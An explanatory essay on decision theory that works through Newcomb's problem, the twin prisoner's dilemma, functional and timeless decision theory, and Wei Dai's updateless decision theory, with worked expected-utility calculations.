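# Functional decision theory, shared decision procedures and moral obligation across possible worlds

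## What problem led to theories that choose the output of a procedure?

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of what an agent should rationally do, given what she believes and wants. Older decision theories treat her as choosing an act, such as pressing a button or reaching for a box, while FDT and UDT treat her as choosing the output of her decision procedure, the method by which she turns her beliefs and wants into a choice. The difference matters when the same procedure runs in more than one place, for instance in a copy of the agent or in the mind of someone who predicts her accurately, because the procedure then has the same output in all of those places.

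An agent who chooses for every run of her decision procedure seems to be doing something like laying down a law. Some of those runs may affect people she will never meet, including people in worlds that never came about. Whether she has moral obligations to them depends first on whether the theory of choice is right. That theory addresses two older puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma between twins and Newcomb's problem.

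### Expected utility and some other terms

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies, and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. If she studies, passing has utility 1 for her and failing has utility −8. If she doesn't study, passing has utility 5, because she has also had some fun, and failing has utility −2. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

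One act *dominates* another when it turns out better in every possible circumstance. Dominance is usually an excellent reason to choose an act, but it would mislead the student. Not studying looks better whether she is going to pass or fail, because either way she will have had the fun. This comparison ignores the fact that studying makes her more likely to pass. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which side is making the same mistake.

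A few more terms recur in this literature. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. For example, a coin might land heads in one world and tails in another. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before seeing some piece of evidence, such as one half for heads before she looks at the coin. When she sees heads, she *updates* on the evidence, which means she drops the tails worlds and becomes certain, or nearly certain, of heads. A *function* pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 7 and 5 with 12. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method for working out a function's output, such as adding the units column first and carrying the ten. A *copy* is a second system that runs the same algorithm from the same starting state. If two computers run the same program this way, each is a copy of the other.

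### Two meanings of "if"

To calculate an act's expected utility, an agent needs to know how probable each circumstance is *if* she performs the act. The two standard theories interpret this "if" differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has performed the act, treats that as a piece of news, and asks how likely each circumstance looks in the light of it. Her rule is to choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. Under causal decision theory (CDT) she counts only what the act would bring about. Her probabilities for everything outside her causal influence stay where they were, and her rule is to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. For an act A, and circumstances S₁ and S₂ that A cannot affect, the two sums are:

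- EDT: V(A) = P(S₁ given A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ given A) × u(A, S₂)
- CDT: U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂)

Here P is probability and u is the utility of the outcome. The letters V and U come from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that in 1978 they developed a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis.

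CDT and EDT usually favour the same act, because an act is usually evidence for a circumstance only when it helps to cause it. Studying, for example, is evidence that you will pass an exam because it helps you pass. But one event can be evidence for another without affecting it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no effect on the second. CDT and EDT conflict when an agent's own act is evidence for a circumstance it does not help to cause.

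### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma two people who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that presents FDT, start from a version in which the players are psychological twins. An agent and her twin know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations, but they sit in separate rooms and neither can influence the other. The payoffs, in dollars that stand for utility, are these:

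| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

An agent who follows CDT knows that her act cannot affect her twin's, so she assigns the same probability p to her twin cooperating whether she cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives her p × $1,000,000. Defecting gives her p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each of them gets $1,000.

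A follower of EDT lets the probability that her twin cooperates vary with her own act. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, since the twin thinks as she does, and she can expect about $1,000,000. If she defects, she can expect about $1,000. So she cooperates, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000,000.

The theories can conflict even when the players are far from perfectly alike. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with prison terms where the agent is only 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight. If each year counts as −1, the EDT sum is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence, so a follower of EDT stays silent. A follower of CDT confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever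 her partner does.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the second puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. If it expected her to take only box B, it put the million there; if it expected her to take both, it left box B empty. The predictor has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

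For a follower of EDT, her own choice is strong evidence about what the predictor did. Given that she takes one box, the probability that box B is full is 0.99, and given that she takes both it is 0.01. Her two values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares once print $999,000 for the first value by mistake. Their later calculation and Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) both give $990,000.) The calculation requires her to give each option a nonzero probability beforehand, because conditional probability is undefined for an act she is certain she will not perform.

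Under CDT the agent again uses one fixed probability p, this time that box B is full, because nothing she does now can change whether it is. Taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If p is 0.01, the two values are $10,000 and $11,000; if p is 0.99, they are $990,000 and $991,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

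Both answers have had many defenders. After Martin Gardner wrote about the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1973, he gave the many letters he received from readers to Nozick, whose response makes up much of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up. Philosophers slightly favour two boxes. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 39% of 1,071 respondents favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer.

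Two-boxers support their choice by imagining that the agent has a friend who can see into box B. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will advise her to take both boxes. She knows this without hearing the advice, and it would be odd to go against the advice of someone who has all the facts and wishes her well.

One-boxers can answer that two-boxing repeats the student's mistake. Dominance misled the student because her chance of passing was not independent of whether she studied, and the chance that box B is full is not independent of how many boxes the agent takes. Nozick had considered this answer and gave a counterexample. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also produces an inclination toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing an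 academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the son's choice of career cannot change who his father is. On this view, dominance fails only when the act *influences* the circumstances, as studying does, and not when it is merely evidence about them. Nozick also warned against relying too heavily on such parallels, since whatever makes one case clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently, and a one-boxer may well deny that a predictor is like a gene.

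### Lewis's argument that the two puzzles are one

Under CDT, the calculations for the two puzzles are the same, and defecting and two-boxing each come out $1,000 ahead. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this is not a coincidence. He restated the prisoner's dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and taking it corresponds to defecting. Each also receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand, and nothing he does can affect whether he gets the million. Newcomb's problem differs only in the condition for getting the million, which the agent receives if and only if someone predicts that *he* will leave the thousand.

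Lewis then turned Newcomb's problem into a prisoner's dilemma in stages. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nor does anyone have to form a belief about what the agent will do. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process that could be used to predict his choice. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of his predicament and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, but the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. The condition for receiving the million then changes from "if and only if the predictive process shows that I leave my thousand" to "if and only if you leave yours". A prisoner's dilemma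 is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

The two conceptions of rationality can conflict even if a fellow prisoner is a far worse guide to one's choice than Newcomb's predictor. Lewis calculated that they conflict when the agent thinks this guide is more than (1 + r)/2 reliable, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss. Below that threshold, defecting is rational on either conception.

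If Lewis is right that a prisoners' dilemma is a Newcomb problem, anyone who takes one box because one-boxers tend to get their millions should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Lewis himself held that it is rational to take both boxes, and to defect however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. He also thought the equivalence answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to matter, since prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

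Philosophers still disagree about which prisoner's dilemmas are equivalent to Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that when two players know little about how the other decides, their dilemma is unlike the standard Newcomb problem and defecting is correct. That condition does not hold for the twins, because the example stipulates that they know they reason alike.

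### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers point out that they usually get $1,000,000 while two-boxers usually get $1,000. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because box B was already empty when they chose. He said the predictor had reserved the million for irrational people. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality if it wants to. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. The successful one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while the typical two-boxer took $1,000 rather than nothing.

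Lewis did not expect this to persuade a one-boxer. For someone who measures rationality by V, a predictor cannot carry out an announced plan to give a large reward for the irrational choice, because the announcement would make that choice the best news and therefore rational. One-boxers can thus consistently deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis called the result a standoff. Philosophers still dispute whether getting more utility shows that an agent is rational.

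The reply suits Newcomb's problem better than it suits the twins, since no one in the prisoner's dilemma rewards people for being a certain type. The essay *Can you control the past* makes this point with a cleaner case, in which the agent is a deterministic computer program and its twin is an exact copy, far away, that receives exactly the same inputs. Barring a malfunction, the two will do the same thing, so a sentence that one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's. Yet a CDT calculation includes the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. If the agent assigns a 99% probability to its copy defecting, it calculates the expected value of cooperating as $10,000, even though cooperating in fact brings $1 million. The philosopher John Leslie described a similar case in 1991, with an exact double in another half of the universe. He wrote that to have a bird killed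 there, he need only throw a stone at one here. He called this "quasi-causing", which is not true causation but is just as good for getting things done.

Causal and evidential decision theory both assess a single act by a single body. They differ over whether to count what the act would reveal or only what it would bring about. The twin case casts doubt on their shared starting point, because the same reasoning produces both the agent's act and her twin's. This raises the question of whether an agent chooses a single bodily act or the result of a way of reasoning that exists in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares gave up the single-act assumption, and an agent who follows their functional decision theory cooperates with her twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

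## How does functional decision theory treat one procedure as acting in many places?

An agent who follows functional decision theory asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. When she faces her twin, she reasons that they are both following the same procedure, so they will make the same choice. She does better if both cooperate than if both defect, so she cooperates. She doesn't consider the outcome in which she defects and her twin cooperates, because their shared procedure can't produce it.

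Yudkowsky and Soares say the twins share a *decision function*, a mathematical mapping from inputs to choices. The inputs are what the agent believes, wants and has observed. A decision procedure computes this function, and each run of the procedure is an *instance* of it. One instance may run in the agent's own head, another in a copy of her, and another in the model a predictor uses to forecast what she will do.

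### The two calculators

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they differ in design and no signal passes between them. Anyone who sees one screen can be fairly sure what is on the other, though not certain, because she may have misread the number or a cosmic ray may have upset a circuit. But she won't doubt that the sum itself is the same in both places. An FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, thinks the same way about her own choice and a competent prediction of it.

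An earlier version of the example shows why this is puzzling if one thinks only about causes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, placed one calculator in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both multiplying 678 by 987. Suppose that someone has inspected every physical detail of both machines but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she thinks these equally likely. If her uncertainty were like uncertainty about dice, then after this inspection she could learn nothing more about one screen from the other, and she would have to assign a 25% probability to Mongolia showing 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. But she would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if that happens, because she knows that both screens depend on the same unknown product. Yudkowsky therefore added a node to his causal diagrams for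 the output of the abstract calculation, with arrows from it to both screens.

Yudkowsky denied that this commits him to abstract objects that act on the physical world. He said he included the extra item in the diagram because it yields good predictions and good advice. Yudkowsky and Soares also take no position on whether computations and other logical objects exist. They could have said that the twins depend on each other, and they say that both depend on a function only because this is simpler to explain. The phrase *shared logical core*, for the abstract computation that several instances have in common, can also be read without taking a position on whether such objects exist, just as someone who thinks that numbers are useful fictions can still expect the two calculators to agree.

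### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the calculators *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, so if its output were different, both would behave differently.

If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same answer to the same addition, even on different sides of the universe. A common cause might explain why two calculators on Earth agree, since they share a good deal of history, but it would not explain this agreement. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that different implementations of one function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

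Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it shows. Her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. The example stretches their definition a little, since the scribe copies the answer without computing it. The test seems to be whether a change in the calculator's output would change her note, by whatever route.

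Two things can be correlated without being determined by the same function. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished types from tokens. The word "the" is a single *type*, and each appearance of it on a page is a *token* of that type. An agent who follows CDT imagines changing one token, her own act at that moment, while an agent who follows FDT imagines changing the type, and so every token of it. When the FDT agent imagines herself defecting, she imagines her twin defecting too, but she holds fixed whatever does not depend on the function, such as the colour of the walls.

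An FDT agent can seem deluded, as if she thought she could control a piece of mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent in a deterministic world is no better off, since she decides by imagining several acts when only one is physically possible. An FDT agent likewise imagines several outputs, though her function has only one possible output for a given input. If determinism rules out control over the type, it also rules out control over the token. The reply shows that CDT has a similar difficulty, but it doesn't remove FDT's. Supposing that a function returns something it does not return is a *counterpossible*, a logically impossible supposition, and no one has a satisfactory theory of how to reason from these. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wonders why the agent could not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain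 act, since that supposition is not mathematically false.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT and FDT formulas of almost the same shape. With u for the utility of the outcome, they are:

- CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(u | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, or how likely she thinks each possibility is. G is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever a change in one variable would change another. The letter x stands for what she has observed, and a for any act open to her. E(u | …) is the utility she expects on the suppositions after the bar. Act is the variable for what her body does, and Obs the variable for what she sees.

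The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if an agent sets "sprinkler" to "on", the grass becomes wet in her model but the weather forecast stays the same.

Inside the brackets of the FDT formula, "FDT(P, G, x)" names a variable in the agent's own model that stands for the output of the calculation she is now carrying out. She only needs a name for this output and doesn't need to know it in advance, so the formula isn't circular, although it looks that way. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

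The formulas differ in which variable the agent changes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), an earlier conference version of the journal article, offers the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A CDT agent changes Act, a physical fact about her body, while an FDT agent changes the output of her decision function, which changes her act and anything else that depends on that output.

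CDT and FDT also differ in how the agent handles observations. A CDT agent who sees x updates on it and drops the worlds it rules out. An FDT agent keeps the probabilities she had before seeing x and uses x only to determine which variable to change. For example, she changes her function's output for the input "full" if she finds a box full, and for "empty" if she finds it empty.

Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent needs a graph with arrows that start at a mathematical function, and she has to know where those arrows lead. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for these logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In everyday cases, where an act is evidence only for what it helps to cause, FDT, CDT and EDT lead to the same choice.

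### The twins and Newcomb's problem again

In an FDT agent's graph for the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the decision function's output to both her act and her twin's. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate. A CDT agent's graph has no arrow from her act to her twin's.

The same reasoning extends to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, nobody votes unless they expect the other nine to vote. Ten FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, and each ends up $999,000 better off without needing to be altruistic. The group can also be one agent at different times. Someone who wants to be fit but hates each visit to the gym can notice that next week's decision will be just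 like this week's, so skipping today probably means skipping every time.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, though she does not run it as a twin does. In FDT's causal graph, arrows therefore run from the procedure's output to both the agent's act and the prediction. Changing the output changes how likely box B is to be full, so the expected values are the same as under EDT, and the FDT agent takes one box.

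An FDT agent knows that FDT agents take one box, so she can be 99% sure that the million is already there. One objection is that she should therefore take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine taking both, she has to imagine her decision function returning a different output, and then the prediction would have been different too. She refuses to vary her act while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it, but she does not believe that any signal travels back in time. They compare the two-boxer's dominance argument to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 shows 3159, while the sum is still 7336.

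A two-boxer will reject this comparison because she asks what would happen if the body in front of the boxes reached for both of them, whatever its owner's function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, and conclude that dominance cannot show which way is right. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility a theory's followers usually get, a standard two-boxers had already rejected.

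### Appointments with Death

Soares and Levinstein concede that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to support either side, so they look for clearer cases in versions of an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death already had an appointment with him. In their versions, Death is a perfect predictor who has already chosen the meeting place. The agent dies if she is there and survives if she isn't, and she values survival at $1,000.

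In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the agent can stay or flee for free, or she can pay $1 to let a truly random coin decide. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so she has a 50% chance of surviving if she buys it. If she doesn't, she will certainly die. On the leading versions of CDT, the agent turns the coin down even though she knows she will die without it. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so at least one of the two cities seems to offer a 50% or better chance of survival. If survival is worth $1,000 to her, that chance is worth at least $500, while the coin is worth only $499 after its price. An FDT agent buys the coin, because Death will be wherever her function sends her, which makes staying and fleeing both worth nothing.

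Soares and Levinstein then add a third destination. Climbing Mount Olympus costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to this agent. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in Damascus** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Agent in Aleppo** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Agent on Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

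Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so a CDT agent never climbs. She dies in Damascus or Aleppo and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the diagonal of the table, where she and Death are in the same place, and chooses to climb the mountain.

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may not be persuaded by the Olympus case, since climbing is dominated just as one-boxing is. The random coin is harder for her to dismiss, because neither city is better than the coin in every circumstance. Staying in Damascus is worse than using the coin if Death is there, and fleeing to Aleppo is worse if he is in Aleppo. Soares and Levinstein leave open the possibility that some other version of CDT might favour buying the coin.

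### Blackmail by letter

A follower of EDT also buys the coin and climbs the mountain. The appointments with Death therefore count against CDT but give no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Such a reason would have to come from a case where an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision function.

The *smoking lesion* is a traditional philosophical example. It imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. On a simple reading, a follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while followers of CDT and FDT smoke. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent's graph has no arrow from her decision function to the cancer. Yet Yudkowsky and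 Soares advise philosophers to abandon the example. It only works if the agent doesn't know her own desires. If she knew she loved smoking, she would already have evidence of the lesion, and smoking would add none. The example also assumes that she differs from the people around her. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a case without these faults, called *XOR blackmail* after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether this is true, and forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

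- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. We assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs. A follower of EDT reasons that, under the letter's terms, paying implies that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing implies that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Knowing her own desires perfectly would not help her. Anyone who can predict her well can keep taking her money by arranging for her payments to be good news.

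An FDT agent starts from the probability of termites before the letter came, which we can call p. Setting her output to "pay" means that the letter comes only when the house is sound. Setting it to "refuse" means that it comes only when the house is infested. Neither setting alters p. Her expected losses are:

- Pay: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- Refuse: p × $1,000,000

If p is 10%, for instance, the losses are $100,900 and $100,000. Refusing is better unless termites are certain, so she refuses.

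A CDT agent also refuses, but she has a different view of what would have happened had she paid. If she has termites, she thinks she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. That would mean an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come.

The case counts strongly against an EDT agent who first updates on the letter and then treats her act as evidence about termites. It counts less strongly against EDT in general, because the blackmailer exploits her updating as much as her treating the act as evidence. If she had settled her response before any letter arrived, when being someone who refuses was no evidence of termites, she would have made the same calculation as the FDT agent and refused.

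### The transparent Newcomb problem

A variant of Newcomb's problem by the computer scientist Gary Drescher tests how each theory handles observations. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before she chooses. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A *on seeing both boxes full*. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

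Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes. They have updated on what they see, so they value two boxes at $1,001,000 and one box at $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so they seldom find a full box.

An FDT agent who sees that box B is full asks what her decision function should return for the input "full". She still considers the worlds in which box B is empty, because her function's output for "full" also affects how likely she was to see the box full. In those worlds, her act depends on what her function returns for the input "empty". Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if she finds box B empty.

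Suppose the output for "full" is to take one box. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves it empty, and the agent gets $1,000 if she then takes both boxes. If the output is to take both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty with probability 0.99, and the agent again gets $1,000 if she takes both. With probability 0.01 the predictor wrongly fills box B, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The two sums are:

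- One box on seeing "full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Both boxes on seeing "full": 0.99 × q × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the constant in the two-boxing sum as "$110,00", a misprint for $10,010.) An agent who finds box B empty has every reason to take the $1,000 from box A, so q should be 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. Whatever the value of q, one-boxing is worth over $978,000 more.

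The FDT agent sees a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and takes only the million. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her reasoning in terms of the thoughts she is having, which are the procedure she runs when she sees a full box. If those thoughts led her to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and shown her an empty box, and she would not be having these thoughts.

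They also argue that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold here, because seeing the contents of box B leads her to a choice that leaves her poorer. It is odd for a rational agent to want this, since she could always ignore what she saw. An FDT agent has no use for the blindfold.

This result is more radical than one-boxing in the original problem, because the agent now knows that the million is in the box and still leaves the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safe. Many people who would take both transparent boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay.

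### Twins who learn different things

Because an FDT agent's observation picks out which variable she changes, two copies who observe different things change different variables. The forum post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows how this can go wrong. Someone clones a deterministic agent, then tells one twin at random that she is the guard and the other that she is the inmate. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always gets one point more than she would as the inmate:

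| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard and the inmate each change the function's output only for their own input, "guard" or "inmate". A function can return different outputs for different inputs, so neither change carries over to the other twin. Each treats the other's act as fixed and defects, and they get 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3. An agent who foresaw such a game would want to stop following the published formula before the game began.

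Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. They add that the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. Before she knows her role, the agent compares four policies. Cooperating in both roles gives her an average of 3.5 points, cooperating in either role alone gives 0.5, and defecting in both gives −0.5. She chooses to cooperate in both roles, and so does her twin. When a commenter pointed out the footnote, the post's author accepted that the policy version solves the problem.

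### From timeless to functional decision theory

The idea that an act can be a means to something it does not cause is older than FDT. According to Tom Clark's review of Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, Drescher argued that a choice can have a "subjunctive means-end relation" to certain earlier conditions. On this view, it can be rational to act for the sake of something one knows is already true, as when an agent leaves $1,000 behind for the sake of a million she can already see. Clark admitted that he did not find this intuitive on a first reading. Drescher returned to the subject in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, arguing that even machines in a deterministic universe can make real choices.

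Yudkowsky developed *timeless decision theory* (TDT) at about the same time. He summed it up in a 2009 forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". This includes the output of every other instance and simulation of that computation. His 2010 paper set out the theory at length, with the diagrams in which arrows run from an abstract calculation to physical events.

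One exchange under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* concerned a case in which an agent does better by not following TDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. A TDT player has an even chance of meeting another TDT player or a player that someone else has entered. If the entrant follows CDT, the TDT player expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, since other TDT players would defect along with her. So she cooperates, and the CDT entrant defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT entrant would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which other parties respond only to what the agent decides. In this game they respond to how her decision depends on theirs, which he counted among the theory's open problems.

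Yudkowsky and Soares used the central idea of TDT in FDT in 2017. Soares and Levinstein presented their conference paper the same year, and in 2020 Levinstein and Soares published on the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the main philosophy journals. They argue for it there partly with a counterexample to CDT in which CDT counts the best act as dominated.

FDT also draws on updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, partly in response to Yudkowsky's ideas. The Alignment Forum's page *timeless decision theory* explains that a TDT agent updates on her observations before she calculates expected utility, so she counts the effects of her computation only in the worlds her evidence leaves open. Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to cover Dai's theory as well as TDT, and invited him to be a co-author. He declined; they had described FDT as a change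 from physical to logical causation, which keeps it close to CDT, whereas he had intended his theory to be much closer to EDT.

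## Why does updateless decision theory count worlds the agent knows are not actual?

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent looks at a full box and still gives weight to worlds in which the box is empty. Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this a general rule. An agent who follows it never drops a possible world from her calculations merely because of what she has seen. She ignores a world only if her choice makes no difference to what happens there. Her choice makes no difference in most of the worlds her evidence rules out, so she usually behaves as if she had updated on it. She behaves differently when something in another world depends on what she would do in this one.

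### Dai's proposal

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S takes an input X, which contains all of the agent's memories and current perceptions, and returns her decision, Y. To find the best output for X, Dai considers what would happen if S returned each possible output.

Some of the consequences are purely mathematical. If a larger program runs S on the input X and uses the answer, then choosing Y determines the answer that program gets, and someone who knows the rest of the program can work out what it does next. Choosing an output for S also affects programs that depend on S without containing it, such as a program with a different algorithm that always gives the same answers as S, or one with an algorithm that returns only the first bit of S's answer.

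Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent doesn't know which program the universe is, so she considers a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, which are her possible worlds. An *execution history* is a record of everything that happens when one of these programs runs. Her utility function covers the whole list of histories at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation compactly:

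1. Take the input X and one possible output Y.
2. For each combination E of execution histories, one for each world, estimate the probability M(X, Y, E) that the worlds would run that way if S returned Y for X.
3. Multiply this probability by the utility U(E), and add up the results for all the combinations.
4. Do the same for every other output, and return the output with the highest total.

In symbols, the agent maximises EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), where the sum runs over every E.

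M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", is a placeholder. What a program would do if S returned Y is a question of logic, and Dai had no general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not been proved or disproved. He also left open how to translate what a person wants into preferences about programs.

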